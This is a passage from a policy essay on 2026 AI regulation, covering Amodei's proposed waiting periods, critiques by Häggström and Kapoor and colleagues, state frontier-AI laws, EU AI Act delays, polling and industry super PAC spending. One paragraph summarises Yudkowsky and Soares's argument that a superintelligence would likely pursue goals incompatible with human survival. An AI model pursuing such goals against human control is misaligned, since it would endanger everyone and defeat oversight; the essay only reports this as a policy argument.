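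In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the third.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

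Häggström, who thinks companies should stop altogether, compares the labs to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first pictured Amodei slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but after reading about the 14 days, he changed the lower speed to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Some arithmetic supports his complaint. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Anthropic's models will follow once AI is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is closer, but the actual delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

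The longer waits could also lead to deaths. If they postponed lifesaving AI by 18 months, about 92 million people (1.1% of the world's population) would die in the meantime, which is the kind of loss Bostrom emphasises. Assuming that AI would have saved all of them, and counting only the number of lives, the waits would be worthwhile if they lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1.1 percentage points. Amodei evidently thinks they would, but he doesn't estimate either the deaths from waiting or the reduction in risk.

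His five principles also do nothing to protect people's jobs, though he lists job losses among AI's harms. The proposed tests cover biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Jobs are among the things Americans most expect AI to damage, so a law that followed his outline exactly might do little to calm the public.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a similar but weaker approach, with shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards worked. Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman don't mention any role for government, a waiting period or any means of enforcement.

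### Faster institutions

Other researchers doubt that the speed of AI development matters as much as both sides assume. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Kapoor and Narayanan had compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

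Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so patients could wait almost as long as before. The researchers want to find out whether drug testing can become faster too. Trial length considerably affects how much a delay to an AI model matters. If a drug spends eight years in trials, getting the model 90 days sooner saves at most 90 days, while reforming the trials might save years.

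They also count the harm done by protecting existing arrangements, which supporters of regulation tend to overlook. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and bans on legal advice from AI. People who would have avoided a crash or won a case never find out, so these losses are as hard to notice as most of AI's benefits.

They recommend resilience against AI's dangers, meaning a society that can withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, in which case restricting a few labs can't be the only defence. Ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the cyberattacks the NCSC saw in 2026, which supports their view. But resilience protects much less against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

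### A ban

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that one harm, human extinction, outweighs everything else about AI. They say that an AI's goals come from training, and that developers neither design nor understand them. They conclude that a superintelligence would probably have goals incompatible with human survival, and that people would get no second attempt. They want an international treaty that would make it illegal to own more than a handful of the most advanced AI chips without monitoring.

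They don't deny that a superintelligence under human control could do enormous good, but they give the benefits little weight because they think nobody would live to enjoy them if it were built with current methods. That reasoning holds if the risk is above 95%, as Yudkowsky believes. If the risk is 5%, a ban would give up a great deal, including any benefits from systems more capable than today's but too weak to threaten anyone.

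Amodei and the supporters of a ban both want to prevent extinction, and Amodei says he would stop if he thought safe AI was impossible. They disagree less about values than about whether safety research can succeed in time. Trump would have to change his mind about whether the danger exists before either proposal made sense to him.

### What legislators have chosen

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for something risky, and that smaller models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He said this approach could give the public a "false sense of security" and hold back useful innovation.

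The laws that followed ask for less.

| Law | Who it mainly covers | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force |
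| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audit | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of AI for purposes such as hiring | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |

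The three state laws enacted so far mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing and let others check it. None imposes a waiting period, so in the invented example of the medical AI system, the company could release the system immediately, and even less of its benefit would be lost than under the one-month test. The laws would also prevent less harm, unless the company became more careful because of publicity or an auditor's findings. New York's legislature first passed a version banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law before signing it.

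The revenue threshold addresses much of Sacks's objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework in New York, while a company above $500 million can easily afford to. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a small company could publish a powerful open model and escape most of the duties. This is close to the problem Newsom saw in SB 1047.

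The EU has produced one of the few official estimates of what AI rules cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, so the supplier would pay roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. Researchers working for the Commission reached such figures by estimating how many hours each task, such as keeping records, would take and multiplying by a typical labour cost. The Commission described the main benefits, such as fewer violations of people's rights, without giving them a value in euros.

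In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by a year for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had said that its wider package of digital reforms would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. There was also a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. But nobody estimated how many people would wrongly lose a job or a loan during the 16-month delay. Revesz's warning about the EPA applies here as well, since it is easier to argue from a saving that has been estimated than from a harm that has not.

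### Public opinion and salience

The United States would probably have a federal AI law by now if public opinion determined policy. In May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

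However, voters can call AI regulation urgent and still choose a candidate because of food prices. Before the midterms, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that affordability and safety were dominating the campaigns and that AI was not yet a top-tier issue. In TrueDot's survey, very few voters named data centres as their top issue, even though they are the part of AI that people most often organise against.

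Young adults are more negative about AI than older adults in most surveys, but they are less likely to see regulation as urgent. In the poll that Balara describes, 69% of voters under 30 called it urgent, compared with 84% of those over 65. Perhaps young adults expect less from government. A legislator who looked only at hostility to AI would misjudge which voters most want a law.

Politicians can also choose the poll result they want, because results depend partly on how the question is worded. In 2024 a poll for supporters of SB 1047 found that 77% of Californians favoured the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% support after telling people that the bill could make small start-ups pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not following bureaucrats' orders. Most Californians had probably never thought about the bill, so Newsom could veto it without clearly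 defying the public.

### The industry's money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, funded by OpenAI's president and some of OpenAI's investors, wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation and has received $1 million from Amodei. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

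Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent about $21.3 million of that (42%) supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature. They became much more cautious after the primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

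Public opinion therefore seems to have changed the industry's tactics, even though it hadn't changed federal law. Spending by AI super PACs appears to have had little effect. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, including their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Democrats won both houses of Congress that day, so many of these candidates might have lost anyway.

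Very little of the money went towards showing people what AI does for them. Axios notes that the companies' political spending is mostly meant to stop regulation, not to improve AI's image. This is odd if their leaders believe the missing-benefits argument, which implies that visible benefits would protect the companies better than friendly legislators would. Perhaps the leaders doubt that advertising works. The optimistic statement in Battiston and colleagues' experiment lowered support for intervention only slightly, and television viewers, unlike the participants, aren't paid to pay attention.

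### What the midterms changed

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped shape key races. Parekh adds that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules for data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. These results suggest that the anger mattered, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and few voters choose a governor over a single issue.

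Policy has followed opinion most clearly where AI affects household bills. In September, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said on television that companies were responsible for making AI safe and that he opposed a moratorium. According to Saunders, that same week Johnson scheduled a vote on who should pay for the power equipment data centres need. The local ballot measures are even better evidence, because voters decided them directly.

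Congress has also defended the states' right to regulate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Opinion polls had shown opposition to the ban, but governors, state attorneys general and children's safety groups had opposed it too, so it's hard to tell whether senators were listening to voters or to other politicians.

Public pressure had even less influence on SB 53. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach, and the legislature drew on their report. The fourth premise of the missing-benefits argument, that public support changes policy, is therefore much stronger for data centres than for rules on frontier models.

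### Why there is no federal law

The low priority voters give AI is a good explanation for why politicians can ignore the majority, but not a complete one. Californians and New Yorkers also care more about other issues, yet their legislatures passed laws. Lobbying doesn't fully explain it either. Companies lobbied in the states too and may have helped weaken SB 1047's successors, but they didn't prevent them. The industry is also divided, since Anthropic's money supports some of the rules that OpenAI's investors oppose.

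Voters' distrust of both parties removes another reason for lawmakers to act, since a party that expects no credit for passing a law has little to gain from a fight over it. In an NBC News poll, 33% of voters said both parties were inadequate on AI and 24% saw little difference between them, while 20% preferred the Republicans and 19% the Democrats (The Washington Times, 2026). Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability, so the companies' own pleas may not help.

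The most important difference between Washington and the states is probably the president. Trump has preferred voluntary promises, such as the self-policing accord the labs signed at the White House on September 29, and has signed an order to curtail state AI laws. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the incoming Congress to want heavy regulation but points out that any bill must get past a presidential veto. Overriding one takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. This explanation also has a weakness, because Democrats run all three states with frontier laws, and their voters want regulation more than Republicans do. But Annenberg found that most Republicans also think the government has done too little.

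The veto may now matter more than the other obstacles, but those obstacles help explain why using it would do a president so little political harm. If AI were the issue that decided most people's votes, Republicans in Congress would take a bigger risk by backing him.

A federal law could also weaken the country's AI rules if it replaced state laws with milder ones. Amodei wants Congress to set a minimum that states can exceed. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill for 2027, but a compromise that Trump would sign might have to limit what states can do. Voters who hear only that Congress has regulated AI may not notice whether the law weakened the existing rules.
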